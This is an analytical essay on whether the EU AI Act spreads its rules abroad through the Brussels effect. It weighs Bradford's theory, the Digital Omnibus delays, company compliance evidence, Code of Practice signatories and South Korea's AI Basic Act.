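# The debate over the Brussels effect of the EU's AI Act

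## Bradford's theory and how the AI Act fits it

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU without a treaty or coercion, driven mainly by the size of the EU's market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the name in a 2012 article and developed the theory in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the first comprehensive one anywhere. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU's member governments wanted the Act to influence regulation abroad. When they approved it in the Council in 2024, the Council announced that the law "can set a global standard" for AI regulation. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, quotes this line as self-congratulation. Observers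 still disagree about whether the Act has set a global standard, partly because they use "Brussels effect" to mean several different things.

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can spread its standards to foreign markets and laws without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. A foreign company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, which are often the strictest it faces. Once it complies, keeping a second, laxer version for other markets may cost more than it saves, so it sells the European version worldwide. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In an August 2025 New York Times essay, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*, Bradford wrote that Apple and Microsoft broadly use the GDPR as their global privacy standard, partly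 because a different policy for each market would be costly and cumbersome.

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the original article, described companies' response as "reluctant emulation": they would often prefer another rule, but losing the European market would cost them more. She also held that the effect was mostly an unplanned by-product of the EU building its own single market. With the AI Act, the EU was public from the start about wanting this effect, but the theory does not depend on intentions.

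### Reach, de facto effect and de jure effect

An American company that sells CV-sorting software to a bank in Frankfurt must follow the Act for that customer, because the Act binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU (Nagrath, 2026, *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*). This direct legal hold on a foreign firm is extraterritorial reach. The Act has a de facto effect if the company then gives a bank in Atlanta the same documentation and human checks, although no law requires it to. If a legislature outside the EU passes a law modelled on the Act, that is a de jure effect.

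Commentators often confuse the Act's reach over foreign firms with the spread of its rules abroad. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026), for instance, is about how the Act applies to firms outside the EU. But an American firm that obeys the Act for its EU customers shows only that the Act works as law inside the EU. People don't say a country's product rules have spread just because importers must follow them.

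Bradford's account of the de jure effect has widened since the 2014 article, in which exporters who already meet EU standards lobby their governments at home to impose the same standards on domestic rivals. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), an interview about the book, lobbying is one route among several. Governments also copy EU law because it is precise, detailed and available in many languages, and because the EU offers technical help with it. The wider version suits AI better. South Korea, which Bradford counts as having passed a version of the Act, legislated well before the Act's rules on high-risk systems applied, so companies that had already adjusted to those rules can hardly have been the main cause.

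### What the Act requires and what applies now

The Act sorts AI systems by how risky their use is. It bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems face the heaviest duties. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product, for example in robot-assisted surgery. Another group faces lighter rules, mostly about transparency, and the Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated.

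The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which other products are built on, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. These providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

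The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules then in application |
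| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

As of December 2026, the AI Act's bans and its duties for general-purpose models apply, but its high-risk rules do not yet. A company that has not yet acted on the high-risk duties for its hiring software is therefore not in breach of them. Companies may prepare for these rules, inside or outside Europe, but no one will be able to compare actual compliance across markets for another year.

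### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission published the AI part of the package on 19 November 2025 (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Parliament's release, in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Some press reports from mid-2026 still give August 2026 for the high-risk rules, but the Council's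 statement on final adoption, published on the site of the EU's diplomatic service, confirms the later dates (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

EU lawmakers explained the delay in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus. They said that the technical standards on how providers can comply, the national authorities and the bodies that check conformity were all late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. European Parliament Research records that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest.

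The Omnibus also loosened some duties. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk on that ground. They removed machinery from the Act's direct application, leaving the Commission to write AI requirements under the separate machinery law, and extended some relief for small firms to slightly larger ones. They also tightened the law in places, adding a ninth ban and giving more powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for AI.

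The final text was also milder than the proposal in at least one respect. Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported that the Commission wanted to drop a registration requirement for systems that companies judge to be low-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the form. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). That seems about right for the high-risk rules, because companies got more time and some exemptions but the core duties stayed.

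### The five conditions

Bradford names five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet at the same time to set rules for the world. In 2021 she thought only the EU met all five.

The jurisdiction first needs a consumer market so large and uniform that foreign companies cannot skip it. The EU still meets this condition for AI, though by a smaller margin than before. According to Nagrath, American firms are the leading suppliers of both models and AI systems to Europe, so they have customers there to lose. The Act also gives them a single legal text for 27 countries. But Berg (2025), in *Europe and the global economic order*, notes that Europe's share of the world economy has been shrinking and will probably shrink further, although the EU's share of world trade has stayed fairly stable. In 2014 Bradford wrote that the EU had the world's largest internal market. By 2025 she was calling it "one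 of the largest and wealthiest".

Market size counts for little unless the jurisdiction also has regulatory capacity, meaning expert institutions with the power to impose heavy penalties for disobedience. On paper, the AI Act does well on this condition. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, its AI Office also supervises most systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group makes both. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

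The EU's regulatory capacity is shakier in practice. In her *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote*, Bradford (2025) said that Europeans are good at passing digital laws but have a hard time enforcing them. Her example was the Irish agency that had to police most of the big American technology companies when the GDPR took effect. Its budget was $9 million, which she reckoned those companies made every ten minutes. Central enforcement by the AI Office should help, because small national agencies won't have to police the most powerful companies. But lawmakers felt they had to specify in the Omnibus that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and the unfinished standards are themselves a failure of capacity. Of the five conditions, this may be the one with the largest gap between the Act's strength on paper and its strength in practice.

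Bradford's theory also requires strict rules. A country with a huge market but lax rules does not export them, because a company that meets a stricter rule elsewhere already satisfies the lax one. Bradford's example is the United States, which has the market and the regulatory capacity but has lacked the political will. The text of the AI Act clearly meets this condition, since it bans some uses outright and puts binding duties on others. Critics' complaints that the Act is too strict also suggest that it qualifies. But a strict rule that starts in December 2027 gives companies a reason to wait as well as a reason to plan, especially when lawmakers have already moved the date once.

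The fourth condition, inelastic targets, is that the rules regulate something that can't easily move to another jurisdiction. Consumers, unlike capital, don't leave when regulation becomes a nuisance, so a company that wants to sell to them must follow the rules where they live. The Act fits this condition well because it applies to AI that reaches people in the EU. A developer that moved its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply if it kept selling to Parisians.

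A company can stop selling to European consumers, or hold back a product or feature. In 2014 Bradford wrote that forgoing the EU market is rarely an option. She now seems more interested in the possibility, as her curriculum vitae (Bradford, 2026) lists a paper in progress with Eileen Li called "Regulating Tech Giants in the Shadow of Exit". If a company can credibly threaten to leave, the inelasticity of consumers protects the regulator less than the theory assumes, because European users may accept strict rules but still object to losing a product.

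Bradford considers the last condition, non-divisibility, the most important in her theory, and it is also the hardest to judge for the AI Act. A product or practice is non-divisible when one worldwide version is cheaper or easier than separate regional ones. The reason may be legal, as with global mergers, which companies cannot complete country by country, so the strictest competition authority decides for all. It may also be technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into the design of a service, or economic, because one production line costs less than two. Bradford adds reputation, since a firm may not want to tell customers elsewhere that it looks after them less well than it does Europeans.

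A provider can adapt only some parts of an AI product to a single market. The recitals on the new ban, for example, list measures that a provider could take to stop its system from producing sexual images of real people without consent. Two of these, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, change the model itself, so a provider that sells one model everywhere would be changing it for every market. Other measures, such as filters on outputs and restrictions on use, leave the model unchanged, and a provider could apply them only in Europe.

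The same split runs through the rest of the Act. Duties that affect training are close to non-divisible, because it would be wasteful to train a large model twice, once to European requirements and once without them. One example is the Act's expectation that developers respect EU copyright rules when training their models. Most of the high-risk duties are easier to divide, because they depend on how a model is used. The same model can be part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but not when it sorts holiday photographs. A company can write the documentation, arrange human oversight and register the system for a bank in Frankfurt without doing any of this in Atlanta. It might still prefer a single product for simplicity, but it has no technical need for one. Bradford's theory therefore predicts a de facto effect in the building of general-purpose models sooner than in the hiring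 and credit tools that carry the Act's heaviest duties.

### Bradford's changing forecast

Bradford's expectations for the Act have dropped fairly quickly. In her August 2025 essay she wrote that the GDPR's pattern "could at least partly hold" for AI, provided that Europe withstood pressure to give up its role as regulator. She pointed to the large American companies that were signing the Code of Practice and to governments working on their own AI laws. At that point she could still describe the EU as adamant that the AI Act was not up for negotiation.

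She was gloomier in her keynote, uploaded that October. She told the audience that until quite recently she might have said this was "Europe's hour". Now she thought the Chinese model of state-driven technology was winning in many ways, because governments everywhere were taking more control and because China offered poorer countries affordable infrastructure that Europe could not match. That worry is mainly about the de jure effect, since a government that builds its networks with Chinese equipment and admires Chinese methods has less reason to copy a European law, however large the European market is.

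After the Commission published its Omnibus proposal, Bradford said in an undated interview with the consultancy Sogeti that "the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us".

The US government has become less willing to let any foreign power discipline American technology companies, and Congress has held hearings that criticised the Brussels effect. Allison and Rugova describe how the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules, though his target was the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets more than the AI Act. Such pressure first affects how strict the EU's rules are, because it makes the political will to keep them tough harder to sustain.

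The threat of punishment outside the EU also weakens non-divisibility, the condition that companies find it easier to offer one version worldwide. Bradford's original theory assumes that companies meeting the strictest standard are safe everywhere, but she now says that the toughest standard "might earn them punishment elsewhere". If so, a single version is no longer the easy option. Her clearest example is content moderation, where removing a post to satisfy European law could provoke a political backlash in the United States or even conflict with American rules on speech. The AI Act less clearly creates such clashes. An American regulator seems unlikely to punish a company for documenting a model or putting a human in charge of a hiring tool. For most of the Act's duties, the risk is political displeasure, which is real but easier for a company to live with than contradictory laws.

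Her other reason is doubt within Europe, where the Draghi report on competitiveness helped persuade many leaders that they had regulated too heavily. This doubt weakens strictness directly, as the Omnibus shows. It weakens capacity too, since Bradford fears "less resolute enforcement" as the AI race intensifies. She also thinks that reopening the Act so soon damages Europe's credibility with the governments that are watching Brussels as they draft their own laws. Credibility is not one of the five conditions, but she said in 2021 that the de jure effect depends on it.

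In the 2014 article, Bradford argued that the greatest check on the EU's regulatory power would come from inside the EU, and that foreign governments could do little because sanctions were an imperfect tool against it. The first claim has held up well. The second looks weaker now, though perhaps not by much where the AI Act is concerned. EU leaders called for action on competitiveness in October 2024, before Donald Trump had won his second term, and the official reasons for the delay are missing standards and unready authorities. American pressure may have made the decision easier, but the record suggests that European doubts were the main cause.

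Neither of Bradford's reasons has much effect on market size, and Europe's consumers are as immobile as ever, but companies' calculations have changed. In the interview she says that some firms may come to run region-specific configurations, which she calls expensive and operationally complex but perhaps necessary. A firm that did so with its AI products could comply fully with the Act in Europe without applying its rules elsewhere.

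## Whether companies apply the EU rules worldwide

A foreign company whose AI product falls under the Act can leave the EU market, keep a separate version for Europe, or apply the EU rules to the product everywhere. Only the last is a de facto Brussels effect. Companies mostly choose by comparing costs, so a small calculation helps show when EU rules can be expected to spread.

### The company's calculation

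Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns 100 a year in the EU before paying 20 to comply with the Act. Making a separate European version would cost another 8 for extra engineering, testing and support. Applying the EU rules in other markets instead would cost 5, perhaps because launches there would be slower.

| Case | Leave the EU | Separate EU version | EU rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
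| Starting numbers | 0 | 100 − 20 − 8 = 72 | 100 − 20 − 5 = 75 |
| Foreign retaliation adds 6 to the cost of extending the rules | 0 | 100 − 20 − 8 = 72 | 100 − 20 − 11 = 69 |
| EU profit is only 15 | 0 | 15 − 20 − 8 = −13 | 15 − 20 − 5 = −10 |

With the starting numbers, the company is better off by 3 if it sells one global version instead of two versions. If a foreign government punishes it for following European rules abroad, at a cost of 6, selling two versions is better by 3. If the company earns only 15 in the EU, it loses money by staying there with either one version or two, so it leaves.

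The compliance cost of 20 is the same in both options that keep the company in Europe. An expensive law can therefore drive a company out, but a company that stays has reason to run a single version only if extending the rules costs less than keeping two. In practice the compliance cost and the cost of extending the rules are linked, since a duty that needs a lot of staff time in Europe, such as human oversight, will also be expensive to extend to customers elsewhere.

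In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) use "cost of differentiation" to mean the cost of keeping separate EU and non-EU versions of a product. They expected it to be high when developers have to practise "early forking", which means changing a fundamental feature early in development and then maintaining two technology stacks in parallel. They also argued that extending the rules might cost little because customers may take EU compliance as a sign that a product is trustworthy. If enough customers outside Europe paid extra for a compliant product, the company would gain from extending the rules even if a separate version cost nothing.

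The calculation doesn't account for delay. A company can stay out of the European market temporarily, launching a product elsewhere and bringing it to Europe months later, once its lawyers approve.

### What forecasters expected

Siegmann and Anderljung, writing while the Act was still a proposal, judged both a de facto and a de jure effect likely for parts of it. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market and expected some of these systems to meet EU rules worldwide, especially medical devices, some worker management systems, certain legal technology and some biometric categorisation systems. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and various government uses, where markets are more regional.

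Siegmann and Anderljung thought that whether companies would apply a rule worldwide also depended on what it required. They considered this more likely for requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They saw a modest chance that companies would keep labels on AI-generated content outside Europe, because removing them there might make a company look dishonest.

The Brookings analysis *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. It expected a clear effect for AI inside regulated goods such as medical devices and industrial machines, because manufacturers save money by running a single production line. Even for these goods, it argued, the EU was unlikely to set the rules alone, since foreign manufacturers and governments could influence the technical standards through international bodies.

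For stand-alone high-risk software, Brookings distinguished between platforms and local products. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on one worldwide network of users, so LinkedIn can't easily isolate a European model, and changes made for the EU would affect users everywhere. A developer that builds a separate CV-screening model for each client can follow the Act for its European clients alone. It might keep performance logs for all clients, because they cost little once the code is written, but it would have little reason to pay for human oversight where no law requires it.

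Brookings expected the least demanding rule, which requires a notice telling people they are talking to a chatbot, to spread most widely. Websites would probably show the notice to everyone because it is trivial to add. Phone apps might not, because companies often release different versions for different countries.

These two forecasts agreed more than their headline conclusions suggest. Both expected global compliance where a company would struggle to separate its European product, and both doubted it where the product was already local. They differed somewhat on software for managing employees. Siegmann and Anderljung counted some of it among the most likely cases of global compliance, whereas Brookings thought vendors might comply everywhere or might charge more for use in the EU.

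No one can test most of these predictions until the high-risk rules apply. The Omnibus has also weakened one of Brookings' stronger cases, because the effect on industrial robots now depends on the separate machinery law.

General-purpose models offer a better test, although the Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for them. Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated that lawmakers might add some, and thought developers might build models to EU requirements so that products based on those models would comply by default. The three categories in the Brookings analysis did not include these models.

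Later forecasts also disagreed. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even in their US operations. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (November 2025) found the effect less apparent for AI than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

### Companies that cite the Act

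The broadest figures come from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study of almost 3,000 companies. The researchers weighted sectors by how much AI threatened workers and human rights, then favoured large companies within each sector. They aimed to draw about 60% of the companies from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. They used a language model to fill in a survey form for each company, based only on explicit statements in public documents such as annual reports and web pages on AI policy. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

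Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of these, 53% cited the AI Act and 12% cited the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari's Euronews article on the Foundation's analysis, reports that 47% of the companies that cited the Act had their headquarters outside the EU.

The percentages make the number of companies seem larger than it is. Roughly 96 companies based outside the EU cited the Act, or 3% of the sample. Hajdari gives the sample as 2,973 companies, one more than the published report does. Of these, 13% is about 386, 53% of those is about 205, and 47% of those is about 96.

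Interpreting the 47% also requires the share of all companies in the sample that come from outside the EU. The published percentages don't include that share, but the report's regional breakdown sets a minimum. It lists 676 companies in Europe apart from the UK, and even if all of them were in the EU, which is unlikely, 77% of the sample would still be from outside it. Companies from outside the EU therefore make up at least 77% of the sample but 47% of those that cite the Act. On these numbers, at least 16% of EU companies cite it, compared with at most about 4% of companies elsewhere.

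Interest outside the EU is also concentrated. According to Hajdari, American companies account for 35% of the non-EU group, or about 34 companies, and just over half of those are in information technology. One in five American IT companies in the sample cites the Act, a substantial share given that the United States has no comparable federal law.

Hajdari also writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But by the article's own account of the Act's reach, a company's headquarters alone doesn't determine whether it must comply, and some of the 96 may be describing how they comply with the law in Europe.

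Citing a law also doesn't show that a company has changed its products. A company might mention the Act to reassure investors, or to describe plans for a tool sold only in Germany. The language model recorded such statements but didn't inspect any products. The researchers found much less evidence of actual controls. Of the whole sample, 12.4% had a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7% had a formal register of their AI models. The method could also miss companies that follow the Act without publishing anything about it.

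Hajdari reports that non-EU companies citing the Act outperform EU companies on AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. This may mean they take the Act seriously, but many are technology companies, which had other reasons to build up AI governance.

Contracts may spread the rules further than these disclosures suggest. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, distinguishes direct legal duties from pressure through customer contracts, market access and reputation. For example, a bank in Frankfurt could require a software supplier in Nairobi to document its system and accept audits. That would contribute to a de facto Brussels effect only if the supplier followed the same practices for Kenyan customers.

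### Who has signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives better evidence of what companies do, because providers of general-purpose models choose whether to sign it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such providers, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Signatories face less paperwork and get more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

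Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the Commission's AI code. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported it would, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

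Meta also refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected to legal uncertainties in the Code and to measures that Meta thought went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act, because the Code is only one way to comply with it.

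In September 2026 Meta signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, alongside Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta evidently accepts some safety commitments, at least when it helps write them. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU's Code, attended the meeting but did not sign.

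### Whether signatories follow the Code outside Europe

A signature shows how a company intends to obey EU law in the EU, but it doesn't commit the company to do the same elsewhere. The EU market helps to explain why companies signed. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* noted that EU countries were among the company's top markets for subscribers. OpenAI is closer to the company in the example above that earns 100 in the EU than to the one that earns 15.

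OpenAI's later documents suggest that it applies at least some of the Code's commitments worldwide. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework to cover both the Code and California's law on the most advanced models. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, as well as the company's response to incidents. The announcement doesn't limit any of this to European users. Such a limit would make little sense for much of the work, because the result of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon holds wherever people use the model.

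It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI does because of the EU. The company also had to satisfy California, and it calls its own Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, the foundation for the new document. Other developers also had safety practices before they signed. In the month the Code came out, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched existing industry practices to the Code's safety and security measures. Where a company already did what a measure calls for, it can comply globally without changing anything. The White House commitment will make it harder still to attribute signatories' future audits to the EU.

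Watermarks are a slightly stronger case. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company has endorsed a second EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. OpenAI was extending its hidden watermarks from images to audio, and planned to expand such measures to other outputs, including text, "consistent with our commitments under the Code". It described this as work on its systems in general and did not mention a European version. Siegmann and Anderljung's guess about labels may therefore be coming true, although OpenAI also says the work continues years of its own research.

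Some of the Act's disclosure duties automatically benefit people outside Europe. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, which anyone in the world can read. But compliance was incomplete when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in early August 2026 and judged that 20 more models should have had one.

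Lawyers sometimes describe the spread of the rules more confidently. Christopher Götz of the law firm Simmons & Simmons, quoted in Rossi's *EU AI Act's Next Phase Puts Pressure on Big Tech*, says the Act's reach makes transparency by design "an increasingly global compliance standard". This is plausible as advice to clients who sell everywhere, but he bases it on the Act's extraterritorial reach, not on how companies treat customers outside the EU.

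### Products that Europe gets late, altered or not at all

Europeans often get the same AI products at the same time as everyone else, as they would if companies always found one global version cheapest, but there are well-documented exceptions. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU, relative to the United States, and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at 26% of its releases. Anthropic brought the web version of its Claude 3 Opus model to the EU 71 days late.

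Companies have blamed several European laws for such delays, including the AI Act, as Euronews (2026) reported. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI's researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The British figure supports this finding, since companies held back 7% of their models in the UK, which has kept its own version of the GDPR but has no equivalent of the AI Act. The AI Act may still cause delays, though, because the study's data end in May 2026, more than two months before the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

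Meta has released several AI products differently in Europe than elsewhere. It withheld a multimodal Llama model, which handles images and sound as well as text, and cited an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It also sold its Ray-Ban smart glasses there without their AI features, as CEPA reported. It launched its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to TechRepublic. The glasses are the clearest example of a separate EU version, and they suggest that such a version can be cheap when a company only has to leave out features.

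Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU over what it called "regulatory uncertainties" in a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that Apple reportedly feared having to open its system to rivals, but found the link between that concern and the delay unclear. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested in 2022 that the EU's platform laws might affect how big technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also expected much of the Digital Markets Act to have no strong de facto Brussels effect. In line with that, Apple launched the features outside the EU first.

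## Whether other governments copy the Act

Once a foreign government adopts EU-style rules, companies there must follow them even if they would rather keep a separate version for Europe. This matters most for the high-risk duties, which companies have little commercial reason to apply outside the EU voluntarily. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this kind of legal copying, known as a de jure Brussels effect, was likely for parts of the Act.

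### How the rules could reach foreign law

The simplest way for the Act to spread abroad is for other governments to copy it. Officials who need an AI law can start from a text that European lawmakers spent three years negotiating. But many countries lack the legal and technical experts to administer rules as complex as the Act's, and Almada (2025) suggested in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that this may keep them from copying it.

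In Bradford's original account, other governments copy EU rules because companies that already follow them lobby for similar laws. Almada points out that such companies may instead oppose those laws if they find the rules a burden or can avoid them by making a separate product. A company that can leave features out of its European version, as Meta did with its smart glasses, has little reason to want European rules elsewhere.

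Trade gave other governments a reason to copy the GDPR that they mostly lack with the AI Act. Ben Crum, in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that countries were keen to meet the GDPR's standards so that personal data could keep flowing to and from the EU. The AI Act offers governments no comparable reward, because a Korean company, for example, has to meet the Act to sell in Europe whatever Korean law requires.

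Governments can also adopt European rules less visibly, through technical standards. If European engineers write the standard that everyone uses to test hiring software, a foreign government that refers to that standard in its law also adopts the European rules in it.

### What counts as copying

The best evidence of copying is a statement from the people who drafted the later law. Timing helps too, since a bill that predates the Commission's 2021 proposal can't have come from it. Shared wording and categories are harder to interpret, because both laws may draw on a common source.

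South Korea's definition of an AI system, for example, is very similar to the EU's. In CSET's translation of the Korean law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an AI system is one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying levels of autonomy and adaptability. The resemblance doesn't show that Korea copied Brussels, because the EU took much of its definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had already agreed on principles for AI.

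Duties that a foreign law shares with the AI Act are weak evidence of copying if the legislature could have taken them from elsewhere. According to CEPA, an international standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023 already requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions and monitor performance. A law provides stronger evidence if it shares one of the EU's less obvious choices, such as sorting systems into risk classes by a fixed list of uses instead of judging each case separately.

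### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Bradford counts South Korea's AI Basic Act as a version of the EU law. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Korean law's origins. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the science ministry against the EU model in 2021 and later belonged to the presidential council that called for the Korean law to change. Park is therefore partisan, but also watched the drafting closely.

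The Korean government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019 without prompting from the EU, but the law's form came mostly from the EU's Act. The ministry consulted experts as soon as the Commission published its proposal, and lawmakers introduced an early bill in July 2021. Later bills used the EU's term "high-risk AI" until the National Assembly changed it to "high-impact AI" in 2024. Park traces the new term to a Canadian bill. The Assembly passed the law on 26 December 2024, less than five months after the AI Act entered into force.

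The Korean ministry named the EU Act as a source for its guideline on operators' duties, along with the American NIST framework and a guideline from Korea's standards body. It has also said it will revise its guidance on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template, so that companies can use the two together.

Park attributes Korea's choice to domestic politics. The ministry wanted a law quickly and authority over a new technology before other agencies claimed it, while activist groups and progressive lawmakers wanted strong safeguards. In this account, Korea is a case of imitation, because companies that had already adjusted to EU rules played no part in the decision. American software firms did lobby, but for clearer definitions and lighter reporting requirements.

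The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both apply across industries and reach foreign companies (for the Korean law, see Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Korea requires foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as an average of a million Korean users, to appoint a local representative. The laws differ mainly in who owes duties to whom. Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool to a company that uses it to screen an applicant. Under the EU Act, the developer and the company both have duties meant to protect the applicant. The Korean ministry treats the company as a "user", so the developer mainly has to protect the company. Park thinks this gets the purpose of AI regulation wrong, and it is hard to disagree, since applicants can't protect themselves by contract as a company can.

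South Korea's list of high-impact uses looks much like the EU's high-risk list. It includes hiring, loans, student assessment, public services, medical devices and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. It also names nuclear facilities and drinking water, but has no separate entries for migration or the courts. This overlap is the strongest sign of borrowing on paper, but the ministry has narrowed the category so far that, by its own account, few uses qualify today apart from highly autonomous vehicles. For example, its guideline covers fully automated hiring, so software that ranks applicants for a human recruiter would be high-risk in the EU but probably not high-impact in South Korea.

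Even Korean companies have trouble telling what Korea's AI Basic Act covers. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reported lawyer Kang Ji-won's warning that a lender using its own AI to assess loans might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so falls outside the law. Kang did not endorse that reading but wanted the government to rule it out.

Korea's law requires providers of high-impact AI to manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. Most of these duties have counterparts in the AI Act. But Korea left out the EU's bans, and it only asks companies to "endeavor" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. CEPA also stresses that Korea requires no outside audit before launch. This difference is limited, because EU providers of high-risk systems can often certify their own compliance, as Crum describes.

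Korea's safety duties for the most advanced AI start at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Park traces this part of the law to international AI summits and to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed.

The largest fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or about €21,000 by CEPA's conversion. The EU's limit for breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the fixed amount alone is about 700 times the Korean maximum. The Korean ministry is also holding off on most investigations and fines during the law's first year.

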